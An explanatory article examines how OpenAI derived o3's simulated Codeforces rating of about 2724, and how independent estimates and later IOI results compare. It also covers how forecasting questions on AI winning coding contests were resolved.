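# OpenAI o3's 2727 Codeforces rating, the 2025 competitive programming paper, and the forecasts they did and did not settle

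## Codeforces ratings and the announcement of December 2024

Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests and gives each contestant a rating similar to a chess player's Elo. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a language model it had not yet released, had reached a Codeforces rating of about 2727. In February 2025 the company's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* explained a nearly identical figure, 2724, and reported a gold-medal score on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly programming contest for school students. OpenAI ran o3 on problems from contests that were already over and estimated how it would have done; o3 did not compete in the contests themselves.

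Forecasters had been posting odds on AI and programming contests for some time, and some of their questions turned on exactly that difference. (The results themselves are no longer the frontier. In 2026 an OpenAI model beat leading human programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, as reported in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*.)

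### Points and places

In competitive programming, contestants get a set of algorithmic problems and race to write programs that solve them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) explains that a Codeforces problem consists of a description, limits on the input and an example test, and that the text usually doesn't state the best method. Contestants have to find a method that gives correct answers within the problem's limits on time and memory. A program that checks every possibility may be fast enough for ten numbers but take years for two hundred thousand.

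By default a contest lasts two hours and has five problems, according to the rules that the founder of Codeforces posted under the username MikeMirzayanov, though organisers often change both numbers. Each problem starts with a fixed value in points. The value falls every minute, and each failed submission before the correct one costs another 50 points. A guide by the user djm03178 puts the whole rule in one line. If a problem starts at *x* points, and a contestant solves it in minute *t* of a contest lasting *d* minutes, after *w* failed submissions, the score is

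$$\max\left(0.3x,\; x - \left\lfloor \frac{120\,x\,t}{250\,d} \right\rfloor - 50w\right)$$

Take a 1,000-point problem in a two-hour contest. It loses 4 points a minute, so someone who solves it after half an hour, with one failed attempt, gets 1,000 − 120 − 50 = 830. However late or clumsy the solution, it earns at least 300. (This is the scoring for Division 1 and Division 2 contests, meaning those for higher-rated and lower-rated participants, and for rounds that combine the two. The easier Division 3 and 4 rounds simply count solved problems and use time to break ties.)

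Two further rules make a live contest harder to imitate than the formula suggests. During the contest, the site runs each submission on only some of its tests, called pretests. A program that passes these can still fail the full set after the contest, when it can no longer be fixed, and then it scores nothing. Contestants can also "hack" one another, which a model working through last year's problems cannot do. Anyone who gives up the right to resubmit a problem may read rivals' solutions to it and propose an input to break one, gaining 100 points if it works and losing 50 if it doesn't.

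Codeforces standings also depend on speed. Two people who solve the same problems can rank far apart because one was twenty minutes faster, so anyone who wants to place a model in the standings has to assume a solving time for it.

### Ratings and titles

The points settle each contestant's place, and after that they no longer matter. Only the place affects the rating. In a post on the rating system, MikeMirzayanov describes it as very close to Elo. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, then

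$$P(\text{A ranks above B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two contestants with the same rating are equally likely to finish ahead, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the higher-rated contestant's odds by ten. According to a comment on the user ellr's blog, a contestant rated 1400 finishes above one rated 1600 about a quarter of the time.

Before updating anyone's rating, the site uses these chances to calculate each contestant's expected place, which is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other entrant will finish ahead. Contestants gain rating if they finish above their expected place and lose it if they finish below, and a bigger gap means a bigger change. The highest-rated contestants have an expected place close to first, so they gain little by winning and lose rating by finishing a few places lower.

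The formula gives o3, at 2724, about an 87% chance of finishing ahead of a contestant rated 2400, because the difference is 324 points, $10^{-0.81}$ is about 0.155, and 1/1.155 is about 0.87. The highest human rating at the end of 2024 was 3985, according to the description of the Manifold prediction-market question *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*. That is 1,261 points above o3's rating. $10^{3.15}$ is about 1,400, so o3's chance of finishing ahead of that contestant is roughly 0.07%, or one contest in 1,400.

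So 2724 is a very high rating and still nowhere near the top of the scale. Codeforces gives the title of Grandmaster from 2400, International Grandmaster from 2600 and Legendary Grandmaster from 3000. A person with 2727 would be an International Grandmaster, one rank above the plain "grandmaster" of many reports about o3. (Strictly, o3 held no title at all, because titles belong to accounts that have earned their ratings in live contests.)

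### Models before o3

Simulated ratings, which are estimated by scoring a model on past contests, predate 2024. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports one for DeepMind's AlphaCode system. The researchers used ten contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. For each problem, AlphaCode generated many programs, discarded those that failed the example tests, and grouped the rest to pick a few candidates. The researchers submitted these to the Codeforces judge and calculated where AlphaCode would have placed. With ten submissions per problem, its estimated rating was 1238, within the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months.

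*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as its predecessor, AlphaCode, and reached the 85th percentile. Both systems generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, then narrowed them to ten.

OpenAI's o1 went about it differently. It is a language model that works through a long chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI trained it to do so by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding attempts that succeed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced it in September 2024, gave simulated ratings for three models. GPT-4o, which does no such extended reasoning, got 808. The early release called o1-preview got 1258, and o1 itself got 1673. (A version with extra training for the olympiad, o1-ioi, got 1807.)

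The percentiles reported with these ratings are somewhat suspect. OpenAI put o1-preview's 1258 at the 62nd percentile of human competitors. AlphaCode's rating was 20 points lower, at 1238, but supposedly placed it in the top 28%, or about the 72nd percentile. These can both be true if the two teams compared their models with different groups of people, or with the same site in different years. The ratings are safer to compare, although they also come from different sets of contests.

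### The livestream of 20 December

OpenAI presented o3 on the last of twelve days of launches, in a livestream of a little over twenty minutes that Simon Willison covered in his *Live blog* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, opened, and Mark Chen, the senior vice president of research, went through benchmark results in mathematics and science. Greg Kamradt, of the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle test, announced a record score on that test. Then Hongyu Ren, who had trained the smaller o3-mini, took over. At 10:12 San Francisco time, Willison noted a bar chart of Codeforces ratings that showed o3 at 2727.

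The chart showed o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, with ratings of 1697, 1997 and 2073 from lowest to highest. It did not specify an effort level for o3. A second chart beside it plotted rating against cost, and o3 had the highest of both. The cost was an estimate that OpenAI derived from o1.

| Model | Figure published | Simulated rating | Percentile given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
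| AlphaCode | 2022 | 1238 | top 28% | *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 808 | 11th | OpenAI |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62nd | OpenAI |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 | 89th | OpenAI |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1891 | none | Willison |
| o3-mini, high effort | December 2024 | 2073 | none | Willison |
| o3 | December 2024 | 2727 | none | Willison |
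| o3, early checkpoint | February 2025 | 2724 | 99.8th | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |

o1 appears twice because OpenAI gave it two ratings. In September it had 1673, and on the December chart it had 1891. The size of o3's jump therefore depends on the starting point: 836 points by the livestream's own chart, 1,054 by the September figure. The paper of February 2025 went back to 1673. Even the larger jump is smaller than the distance that remained between o3 and the best human, about 1,260 points.

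Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described the result the same day in posts that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *o3, Oh My*. McAleese wrote that OpenAI had tested the model on "recent, unseen programming competitions", and that its estimated rating of over 2,700 would place it among the best competitive programmers in the world. He had thought this milestone was further off. He compared o3 with his colleague Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a former competitive programmer, whom it had now passed. The comparison is a fair way to convey that the rating is high, but it doesn't show how o3 compares with people rated above 3000.

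OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it had calculated a rating for a model that had never entered a contest. A day later the Codeforces user raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, could find only a short passage in OpenAI's September post about o1, where OpenAI said that its simulation had closely followed contest rules and allowed ten submissions. Another user, di_z, wanted OpenAI to settle the matter by entering live rounds. Most outsiders could not try o3 themselves, because OpenAI was offering early access only to safety researchers. Altman said that the full model would launch some time after o3-mini, which was due around the end of January.

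### The question about winning a contest

The rating could settle little, as a forecasting question that closed eleven days later shows. Metaculus is a website that combines users' probabilities for future events into a single community forecast. Manifold is a prediction market where users bet play money, and the market price serves as the crowd's probability. Both sites give each question resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding which answer was right.

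On 1 January 2024 Metaculus had opened a question by RyanBeck (2024), *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* It was part of Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024), a forecasting competition that grew out of the blogger Scott Alexander's yearly predictions. Entrants had until 21 January to finalize their forecasts, and Metaculus hid the community forecast until February.

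In early January, Mowshowitz went through the prediction contest's questions in *2024 ACX Predictions* (2024) and gave an AI win a 10% chance before looking at any market. Manifold stood at 16%, which he thought was too high. He reasoned that AI could already reach the 85th percentile, but that the best programmers are so much better than the average ones that winning would take something like the 99.99th, and that looked to him like more than a year's progress.

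When Metaculus' question *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* closed, 489 people had made forecasts, and the community forecast was 0.8%, which Metaculus rounds to 1%. The closing forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 1%. They date from the last days of December, when hardly any contests were left to win, so they don't show what forecasters believed in January 2024. The question was still open when OpenAI announced o3, but the news did not move the community forecast much. Metaculus resolved the question as No on 5 January 2025, sixteen days after the livestream.

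That is consistent, because winning a Codeforces contest requires entering it and finishing first, and o3 had entered none. Its rating came from problems in past human contests whose results were already final, so its performance on them could not change the standings.

Even if a lenient judge had counted simulated contests, the rating would not have shown that o3 had won one. A rating measures how a contestant usually does against the whole field, and a win requires finishing above everyone in it. At 2727, o3 would have a chance of about 17% of finishing above any one contestant rated 3000. In a round with ten such contestants, its expected place would be ninth before counting anyone else. It might still come first with some luck and problems that suited it. To show that, OpenAI would have had to publish o3's place in a particular contest, but in December it announced an overall rating instead.

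## How OpenAI calculated the rating

The day after the livestream, Codeforces users were trying to work out what the 2727 rating meant. In *Petition*, di_z (2024) asked whether o3 had solved new problems or old ones, and whether OpenAI had used virtual participation, the site's feature for taking a past contest against the clock. di_z wanted a live test in which an OpenAI engineer would paste in the problems during a round, submit whatever code the model produced, and publish a screen recording afterwards.

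Others wondered about o3's speed. Under Qingyu's post about the announcement, one commenter guessed from the prices that o3 was 40 to 100 times slower than o1-pro, which took about three minutes per question, and asked how it could get past the first problem before the contest ended. raoxj worried instead that o3 was so fast that the rating exaggerated its skill.

### What an instant solver would need

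After a contest, Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating. A contestant with the same rating as the problem has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. raoxj argued that a fast model could earn a rating of 2727 without solving problems rated around 2700 about half of the time. People usually solve problems at their own level late in the contest, when they get less than 60% of the points, but a model that solves easier problems in the first minute gets nearly all of the points for them.

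To see how much this could matter, raoxj looked up the score of the contestant whose performance was closest to 2727 in each of eight recent contests. raoxj then counted how many problems a model would need to solve to get that score if it took them in order and solved each one within a minute, on the first attempt. In pure Division 1 rounds, it would have to solve problems rated 1600 to 1700 every time, and problems rated 2100 to 2400 about 60–80% of the time. In Codeforces Round 980, for example, the target was 2,532 points. Solving the first two problems and having a 69% chance of solving the third, rated 2400, would be enough.

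Adding a failed submission on every problem raised the chances of success that the model needed, but it didn't change which problems it had to solve. raoxj concluded that the skill behind a 2727 rating could be closer to that of a contestant rated 2200 or 2300. A commenter similarly wrote that an average contestant of about that level would probably perform at 2700 too if they had a week for a three-hour contest and their solving times were scaled down.

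The arithmetic is fine. But everything depends on the assumption that OpenAI had credited o3 with its real speed, and it hadn't.

### Twelve old contests

OpenAI explained its method in February 2025, in Appendix B of *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. OpenAI used twelve contests held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024, all after the cut-off date of o3's training data. Four were Division 1 rounds and eight were combined rounds. OpenAI also searched by text similarity for signs that the model had seen the problems in training, and found none. It left out one contest because it was inconvenient to grade an interactive problem, in which the program has to exchange messages with the judge. Otherwise it included every Division 1 problem after the cut-off that it had access to at the time.

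The contests were old, but the problems were new to the model, which answers di_z's first question. OpenAI ran the full set of tests on its own machines instead of using virtual participation. It also submitted solutions for the hardest problems to Codeforces by hand to check that the two graders gave the same results.

o3 had ten submissions per problem, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of them passed the full tests. This is slightly more lenient than a real contest, because o3 could try again after a program failed on a test outside the pretests. OpenAI had no record of which tests were pretests, so it couldn't remove this advantage. The advantage can't have mattered much, because of the 73 problems o3 solved, it solved 62 with its first submission.

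OpenAI scored o3's speed by how fast human contestants had been, not by how long o3 took. For each problem o3 solved, it gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved that problem in the same contest with the same number of failed attempts. On an easy problem in a combined round, many ordinary contestants set that median, so o3 gets a rather slow time. On a problem that only a few people solved, it gets the pace of very strong programmers. OpenAI writes that o3's real thinking time would have produced a higher rating if it had enough processors to run all the attempts at once. This answers raoxj's main objection and the worry that o3 was too slow to finish.

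With a score for each problem, OpenAI could add up o3's total in each contest and find its place in the human standings. The last step was to turn twelve places into one rating. Let $P_i(R)$ be the chance, by the Codeforces rating formula, that o3 with a rating of $R$ finishes above contestant $i$. OpenAI chose the $R$ that makes the observed places most likely. For a single contest, that means maximising

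$$\sum_{i\,\text{below o3}} \ln P_i(R) \;+ \sum_{i\,\text{above o3}} \ln\bigl(1 - P_i(R)\bigr)$$

The maximum occurs where the chances $P_i$ add up to the number of people o3 beat, which means o3's expected place equals its actual place. OpenAI averaged the results so that contests with more entrants didn't count for more. It also ran the calculation on human contestants and recovered their known ratings.

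The result was 2724, which would put o3 among the top 200 active participants on Codeforces. o3 solved about 72% of the problems in these contests. OpenAI adds that the very best people remain much stronger, solving more than 85%.

### 1,162 programs for each problem

According to Appendix B, o3 generated 1,162 samples, or complete attempts, for each problem. OpenAI ranked them with a learned scoring function, a second trained model that estimates how likely a program is to be correct, and submitted the top ten.

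While thinking through each sample, o3 could write and run code, and test its program on the examples in the problem. When those tests weren't enough, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the answers. This behavior emerged during reinforcement learning, without OpenAI programming it in.

For each problem, OpenAI lists how many of the 1,162 samples were correct, so the effect of the ranking can be separated from that of the model. If $c$ samples are correct, the chance that ten random picks include at least one of them is roughly

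$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{c}{1162}\right)^{10}$$

Problem 1916E, from the contest Good Bye 2023, had 6 correct samples out of 1,162. Ten random picks would include a correct one about 5% of the time, but with ranking, o3 solved the problem on its first submission. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a different family of models, gives a formula for the expected number of failures before the first success when the order is random: $(N-k)/(k+1)$, for $N$ attempts of which $k$ are correct. For 1916E that is 1,156/7, or about 165 failed submissions.

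Adding up OpenAI's figures for all 102 problems gives the following.

| Difficulty rating | Problems | Solved with ranking | Expected from ten random samples | Expected from one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2000 | 38 | 37 | 35.7 | 31.2 |
| 2000–2600 | 29 | 25 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 2700–2900 | 11 | 8 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 3000 and above | 24 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| All | 102 | 73 | 61.8 | 45.6 |

Ranking therefore let o3 solve about 11 more problems, most of them of medium difficulty. On the easiest problems, nearly any ten samples would have included a correct one, and on the hardest there was usually no correct sample to select. The scoring function usually selected a correct sample when one existed. Of the 102 problems, 79 had at least one correct sample, and o3 solved all but six of those. On the other 23, all 1,162 samples for each problem were wrong.

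o3 solved 8 of the 11 problems rated from 2700 to 2900, so it could solve problems at the 2700 level, which raoxj had doubted it needed to do. Its failures don't closely follow the order of difficulty for humans, though. For example, 138 samples solved problem 1984H, which is rated 3300, but only one sample in 1,162 solved 1943B, which is rated 2000. A commenter under Qingyu's post had reported that o1-pro similarly solved problems E and F in a live round but repeatedly failed B.

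OpenAI gives no rating for o3 without the ranking. But it rated o1-ioi, the olympiad version of o1, at 1807 without selection, 2092 after discarding programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with its full selection strategy. Ranking also helped o1 in mathematics. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on a competition exam with one sample per problem and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples.

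*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a test built on recent contest problems, describes a method that can be used to estimate o3's rating roughly. The method treats each problem as an opponent and uses the same rating formula for the model's chance of solving it. It then finds the rating that best fits the model's successes and failures, together with a prior assumption about likely ratings. Without the prior, this is the rating at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. For the 102 problems, the method gives about 2830 with ranking, 2525 for ten random samples and 2110 for a single one. The first figure is about 100 points above OpenAI's 2724, so the two scales don't quite match, and the method ignores speed and penalties. Still, the differences suggest that ranking added roughly 300 points and that a single attempt by o3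 was several hundred points weaker than the published rating.

The 2724 rating is a reasonable measure of what OpenAI's whole system could do, because the scoring function used for the ranking had no access to the hidden tests, and human contestants also discard bad ideas before submitting. It is a poor guide to the result of asking the model once. In the body of its paper, OpenAI stresses that o3 does without the hand-designed, coding-specific strategies that o1-ioi needed. That may be true, since the scoring function was learned, but OpenAI mentions the scoring function and o3's 1,162 tries at each Codeforces problem only in the appendix.

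### Estimates from outside OpenAI

Independent researchers have mostly used far fewer samples than OpenAI, and the ratings they calculated for models are much lower. None of them tested the early version of o3 that OpenAI rated at 2724.

*CodeElo* appeared in January 2025, a month before OpenAI's paper, and uses a broadly similar method. It gives the model eight attempts at each problem, finds its place among the human contestants, and works out which rating fits that place. Codeforces itself judges the programs, which avoids the risk that a home-made set of tests accepts a wrong answer. But the method makes no deduction for time, which is the flaw raoxj suspected in OpenAI's. It also leaves out Division 1 contests. The highest-rated model was o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, at 1578. The study didn't include o3, so its results can't confirm or refute the 2724 rating.

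*LiveCodeBench Pro* comes closer. Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems up to April 2025, while the contests were under way and before anyone had posted solutions. They did not publish a rating for o3, but they rated o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside it. With one attempt per problem and high reasoning effort, o4-mini got 2116, about 600 points below the 2719 that OpenAI reported for it.

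Some of that gap comes from the number of attempts. At medium effort, o4-mini's rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten, leaving nearly 400 points unexplained. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the rest is largely due to tools, since OpenAI's o4-mini could run code and theirs could not. A model with a terminal can compile its program, try the sample inputs, and compare its answers with those of a slow but reliable program, as o3 did. It can also run small cases to look for a pattern. Without tools, o4-mini at high effort made unusually many compilation errors, perhaps because it had learned in training to rely on the compiler to catch them.

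Tools surely help, but they probably explain less of the gap than this suggests. The 2334 rating is for medium effort, while OpenAI (2025) evaluated o4-mini at high effort. With one attempt, raising effort from medium to high added 323 points. The gain might be smaller with ten attempts, but it could still account for a good part of the remaining gap.

OpenAI published ratings with and without tools for two later open-weight models. Tools raised gpt-oss-120b from 2463 to 2622 and gpt-oss-20b from 2230 to 2516, gains of 159 and 286 points. In *LiveOIBench*, outside researchers Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took the best of eight samples from gpt-oss-120b on olympiad problems and estimated its rating at 2205. That is 258 points below OpenAI's figure without tools, so tools can't explain the gap, though the two ratings come from different kinds of contest.

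The rating also depends on which contests OpenAI chose. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini's rating at high effort fell from above 2300 to around 1900 over a series of recent rounds. Zheng and colleagues suggest that problem writers may have started choosing problems that are hard for models, to frustrate cheats. OpenAI's twelve contests all date from before o1 came out. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen an easy type of contest, since eight of the twelve were combined rounds, where o4-mini had its lowest rating, 1840.

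Ratings like these are noisy even when the method stays the same. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *When Elo Lies* that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had a rating of 2029 in one report and 1530 in a later one. In their own experiments on five other models, changing the order of right and wrong submissions moved a rating by up to 394 points, and repeating the same eight contests moved one model's average by 349. Results from single contests vary even more. One of the *Nemotron-Cascade* models performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems.

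OpenAI's figure should be steadier than that, because it rests on twelve contests and more than a thousand samples per problem. But twelve contests are not many, and OpenAI gives no margin of error. The differences between December's 2727, February's 2724 and the 2706 that OpenAI gave the finished o3, with tools, are too small to interpret.

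## The IOI 2024 gold score and the question it resolved

The other main result in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* is a model's score on the IOI 2024 problems. The IOI publishes contestants' scores and the medal cutoffs, so OpenAI could compare the model's points with theirs directly, without estimating a rating.

The IOI has two contest days, each with three problems and a five-hour limit. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, for a total of 600, and the organisers divide it into subtasks, versions with easier limits that earn their own points. A program that is too slow for the full problem can still earn the points for small inputs. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask. Scores don't depend on how quickly contestants solve a problem or how many failed attempts they make. According to IOI statistics, the 2024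 medal cutoffs were 359.71 points for gold, 289.31 for silver and 216.97 for bronze, and 34 of the 362 contestants won gold.

In IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 01 September 2024* (2024), an organiser tells the national delegations that contestants very rarely reach the limit of 50 submissions per problem. On the first day, 370 contestants made a little over 8,000 submissions, or about seven per problem each. But 50 is very few for a model that can write thousands of programs, and most of OpenAI's engineering for the 2024 contest went into choosing which ones to submit.

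### The pipeline around o1-ioi

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the actual contest in September 2024. To make it, OpenAI had continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, so that it wrote better C++ and produced programs in the olympiad's format. Around the model, OpenAI built an elaborate test-time strategy, a procedure for generating many samples and choosing which to submit:

1. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks, made a separate version of the problem statement for each one, and sampled 10,000 programs per subtask.
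2. The model wrote generators, which produce random test inputs, and validators, which check that an input obeys the subtask's limits. OpenAI accepted an input if it passed at least 75% of the validators, and used 256 inputs per subtask.
3. OpenAI ran the samples on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into one cluster. This needs no answer key. Correct programs will usually agree with one another, while wrong ones tend to go wrong in different ways.
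4. Each cluster got a score, the average over its programs. A program's score depended on a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the public tests. A cluster lost points every time OpenAI submitted something from it. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating submissions to earlier olympiads.
5. OpenAI then went round the subtasks in turn, starting from the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster. Once it had solved a subtask, it moved on. For any harder subtask that included the solved one, it also threw out programs whose outputs disagreed with the solution it now had.

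o1-ioi scored 213 points in the contest, which placed it in the 49th percentile, four points short of bronze. Submitting fifty random samples per problem would have averaged 156 points, so its method of choosing which samples to submit added 57.

OpenAI also calculated o1-ioi's score without the submission limit. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold. So the model had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the pipeline did not select them within 50 submissions.

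On Codeforces, the full strategy added 407 rating points, 285 of which came from its simplest part, discarding programs that failed the public tests.

### o3 on the same six problems

OpenAI later ran o3 on the IOI 2024 problems. It used a newer version of the model than for the Codeforces rating, with some more recent training data, so the paper's two headline results don't strictly come from the same model.

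The procedure for o3 was much shorter. OpenAI gave the model each whole problem in one prompt, generated 1,024 samples per problem, and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute (roughly, the ones o3 had worked on longest). The model scored 395.64, about 36 points above the gold line.

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 had learned to do for itself much of what the pipeline did for o1-ioi. The main example is the brute-force check that o3 also used on Codeforces. In OpenAI's printed example, o3 wrote a test that generated ten random strings of one to four letters, solved each with both the fast and the slow program, and compared up to three answers per string. All the answers matched. Strings this short catch many logic errors, but they can't show whether the fast program is fast enough.

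This resembles steps 2 and 3 of the pipeline, which also generate inputs and compare outputs. But o3 compares outputs while it is still working and can fix the errors it finds, whereas OpenAI compared o1-ioi's programs after the model had finished, when OpenAI could only pick among them. This might also be why the compute rule worked, since samples with more checking take longer, but OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose that rule.

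### How much of the strategy was gone

OpenAI concludes that o3 beat o1-ioi "without relying on IOI-specific, hand-crafted test-time strategies". This is literally true, because OpenAI had dropped the separate subtask prompts, the clusters and the tuned penalties, and selecting the 50 longest attempts is not specific to an olympiad.

But o3 still needed a thousand attempts at each problem, and a person still decided which ones to submit. The selection rule could also be crude, because OpenAI submitted about one in 20 of o3's samples at the IOI. On Codeforces, where it ranked samples with a learned scoring function, it submitted fewer than one in 100.

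It's also hard to tell how much the rule contributed. For o1-ioi, OpenAI published the score for 50 random samples, but it published no such figure for o3, and no score for a single sample. Nor did it try o3 with the old pipeline. Maybe clustering would have added nothing to o3's score, or maybe it would have added another 50 points. What the run does establish is that a better-trained model with a crude rule beat a weaker one with an elaborate rule, by 183 points. (It did so without using the judge's feedback, which human contestants see after each submission, because the compute rule had already fixed the 50.)

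### The gold-medal questions

Metaculus' question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* opened in September 2022 and resolved to 3 February 2025. The other date on the question's page, 28 November 2025, is the median forecast of the 42 people who took part. The middle half of the forecast ran from 1 March 2025 to 17 December 2026, so the result came almost ten months before the median and about four weeks before the early end of that range.

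Manifold had tied its own markets to the Metaculus question, with one for each deadline. In the "before 2025" version of *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, one trader had bought YES at under 10% in November and early December. When OpenAI announced o3, the trader hoped that some outsiders would get access in time to test it on the 2024 problems. None did, and the market resolved NO on 1 January 2025.

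A YES bet on the "before 2026" version should then have been safe. But Manifold still had it at 87% on 23 February, when OpenAI's paper was already public, and had the "before 2027" version at 86% as late as 12 April. Traders probably hadn't seen the paper. One of them linked to it in a comment and complained that apparently nobody on the site had noticed it. Another possibility is that they doubted Metaculus would accept a test on an old contest. The "before 2026" market, which had only 27 traders, resolved YES on 18 April.

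### Did the run meet the criteria?

The criteria did not require an AI to enter the olympiad. A commenter on Manifold pointed out that an AI could not enter because it isn't human, and that "competes" meant a test under substantially equivalent conditions. The contest also had to be the most recent one, which IOI 2024 was until late July 2025.

The problems had to be new to the model, and this had to be reasonably verifiable. OpenAI says that IOI 2024 took place after the model's training cut-off and that a search found none of the problems in the training data. This is the right kind of evidence, but only OpenAI could check it.

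o3 kept to the 50 submissions, and that requirement matters most, because it rules out o1-ioi's 362.14. The criteria also gave an AI five hours for each set of three problems, on as much hardware as it liked. OpenAI did not report how long o3 took. It probably met the limit, since the samples can all run at once and OpenAI found o3 quick by human standards on Codeforces, but a strict judge would have asked.

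The date is less certain than the result. Under the criteria, the relevant date is the day the AI achieved the score, which OpenAI never published. Metaculus used a date in the month the paper came out. If OpenAI did the run in the last days of December, the correct date would be earlier and the "before 2025" market should have resolved YES. There is no evidence that it did, but no published date rules it out.

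The first gold-level score by an AI during the olympiad itself was OpenAI's at IOI 2025, held in Bolivia from 27 July to 3 August. Counting from that contest makes the Metaculus date about six months later, still well ahead of the median forecast. Manifold's "before 2026" market resolves YES either way.

Even that reading has a weakness. According to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025), one AI company took part on site under supervision, and four took part from elsewhere, where the organisers couldn't guarantee the extent of human intervention. OpenAI, also a new sponsor of the olympiad, competed online. Committee minutes from the IOI (2025) describe online participation as "verified only by the honour system". OpenAI's best-documented contest run is o1-ioi's 2024 entry, which scored 213. The IOI committee had agreed to that entry, and a member of its technical committee hosted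 the portal through which OpenAI submitted the programs.

### After o3

OpenAI argued that training would replace hand-built strategies, and its own 2025 results mostly supported this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, OpenAI used an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models at IOI 2025, none of them trained specially for the olympiad. The best of them had just reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI used another model and a basic heuristic to choose the submissions. Only five of the 330 human contestants finished ahead of the system.

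Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists OpenAI's score as 533.29, with full marks on three of the six problems. The winner, Hengxi Liu, scored 591.23.

In September 2025 OpenAI also dropped the separate selection step, at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams. Mostafa Rohaninejad, who had worked on training o1-ioi, wrote that the reasoning system itself chose which answers to submit, with no purpose-built harness (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and it solved the remaining one on the ninth submission. The best human team solved 11.

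Those systems included models that the public couldn't use. For public models, *LiveOIBench* by Zou and colleagues is a better guide. It contains 403 problems from 72 contests in 14 olympiads, most of them regional or national, with the official tests and the human contestants' results. Counting the best of eight attempts, GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached gold level in half of the contests in late 2025 and finished ahead of 82% of the contestants on average. The high-effort version of o3-mini reached gold in 26%. The gap between these results and OpenAI's sixth place at the IOI may come from its unreleased model, or from more samples and better selection, but the published results don't separate these effects.

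Developers outside OpenAI continued to use hand-built strategies. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a small open model that scored 439.28 on the IOI 2025 problems, one point above the gold line. The model generated programs in rounds of 40, using the judge's verdicts from earlier rounds in each new one. It reached that score with up to 2,000 generations and scored 507.66 with 5,000.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA went furthest in this direction. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* describes Ultra-CC, a large model they trained on other models' worked solutions to competition problems. Their strategy, GenCorrect, runs for five rounds. In each round, the model writes 200 programs for a problem, the system groups them by similarity and submits ten dissimilar ones, and the judge returns a score for every subtask. The next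 round starts from those scores and three of the earlier programs. On IOI 2025, the general version of Ultra-CC averaged 304 points with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds, so sampling, selection and feedback added almost 200 points.

For IOI 2026, in Tashkent, the team changed the last round so that Ultra-CC wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200, along with test generators and validators. The system ran every program on 100 valid inputs, then ranked the programs with a script the model had written. This method is close to the one OpenAI built for o1-ioi two years earlier and then abandoned.

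Ultra-CC scored 535.4 during the contest. The top human score was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system had outscored the best contestant on an IOI problem set. They kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but the run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it.

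| System | Contest | Submissions per problem | Score | Gold line | During the contest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | 50 | 213 | 359.71 | yes |
| o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | 10,000 | 362.14 | 359.71 | no |
| o3 | IOI 2024 | 50 | 395.64 | 359.71 | no |
| OpenAI's ensemble | IOI 2025 | 50 | 533.29 | 438.3 | yes, online |
| Ultra-CC | IOI 2026 | 50 | 535.4 | 361.12 | yes, unofficially |

Scores from different years are hard to compare. OpenAI scored 533 in 2025 and NVIDIA scored 535 in 2026, but OpenAI's score was 58 points below the best human's that year, while NVIDIA's was 37 points above. The gold cutoff fell by 77 points between the two contests, so the 2026 problems were probably harder.

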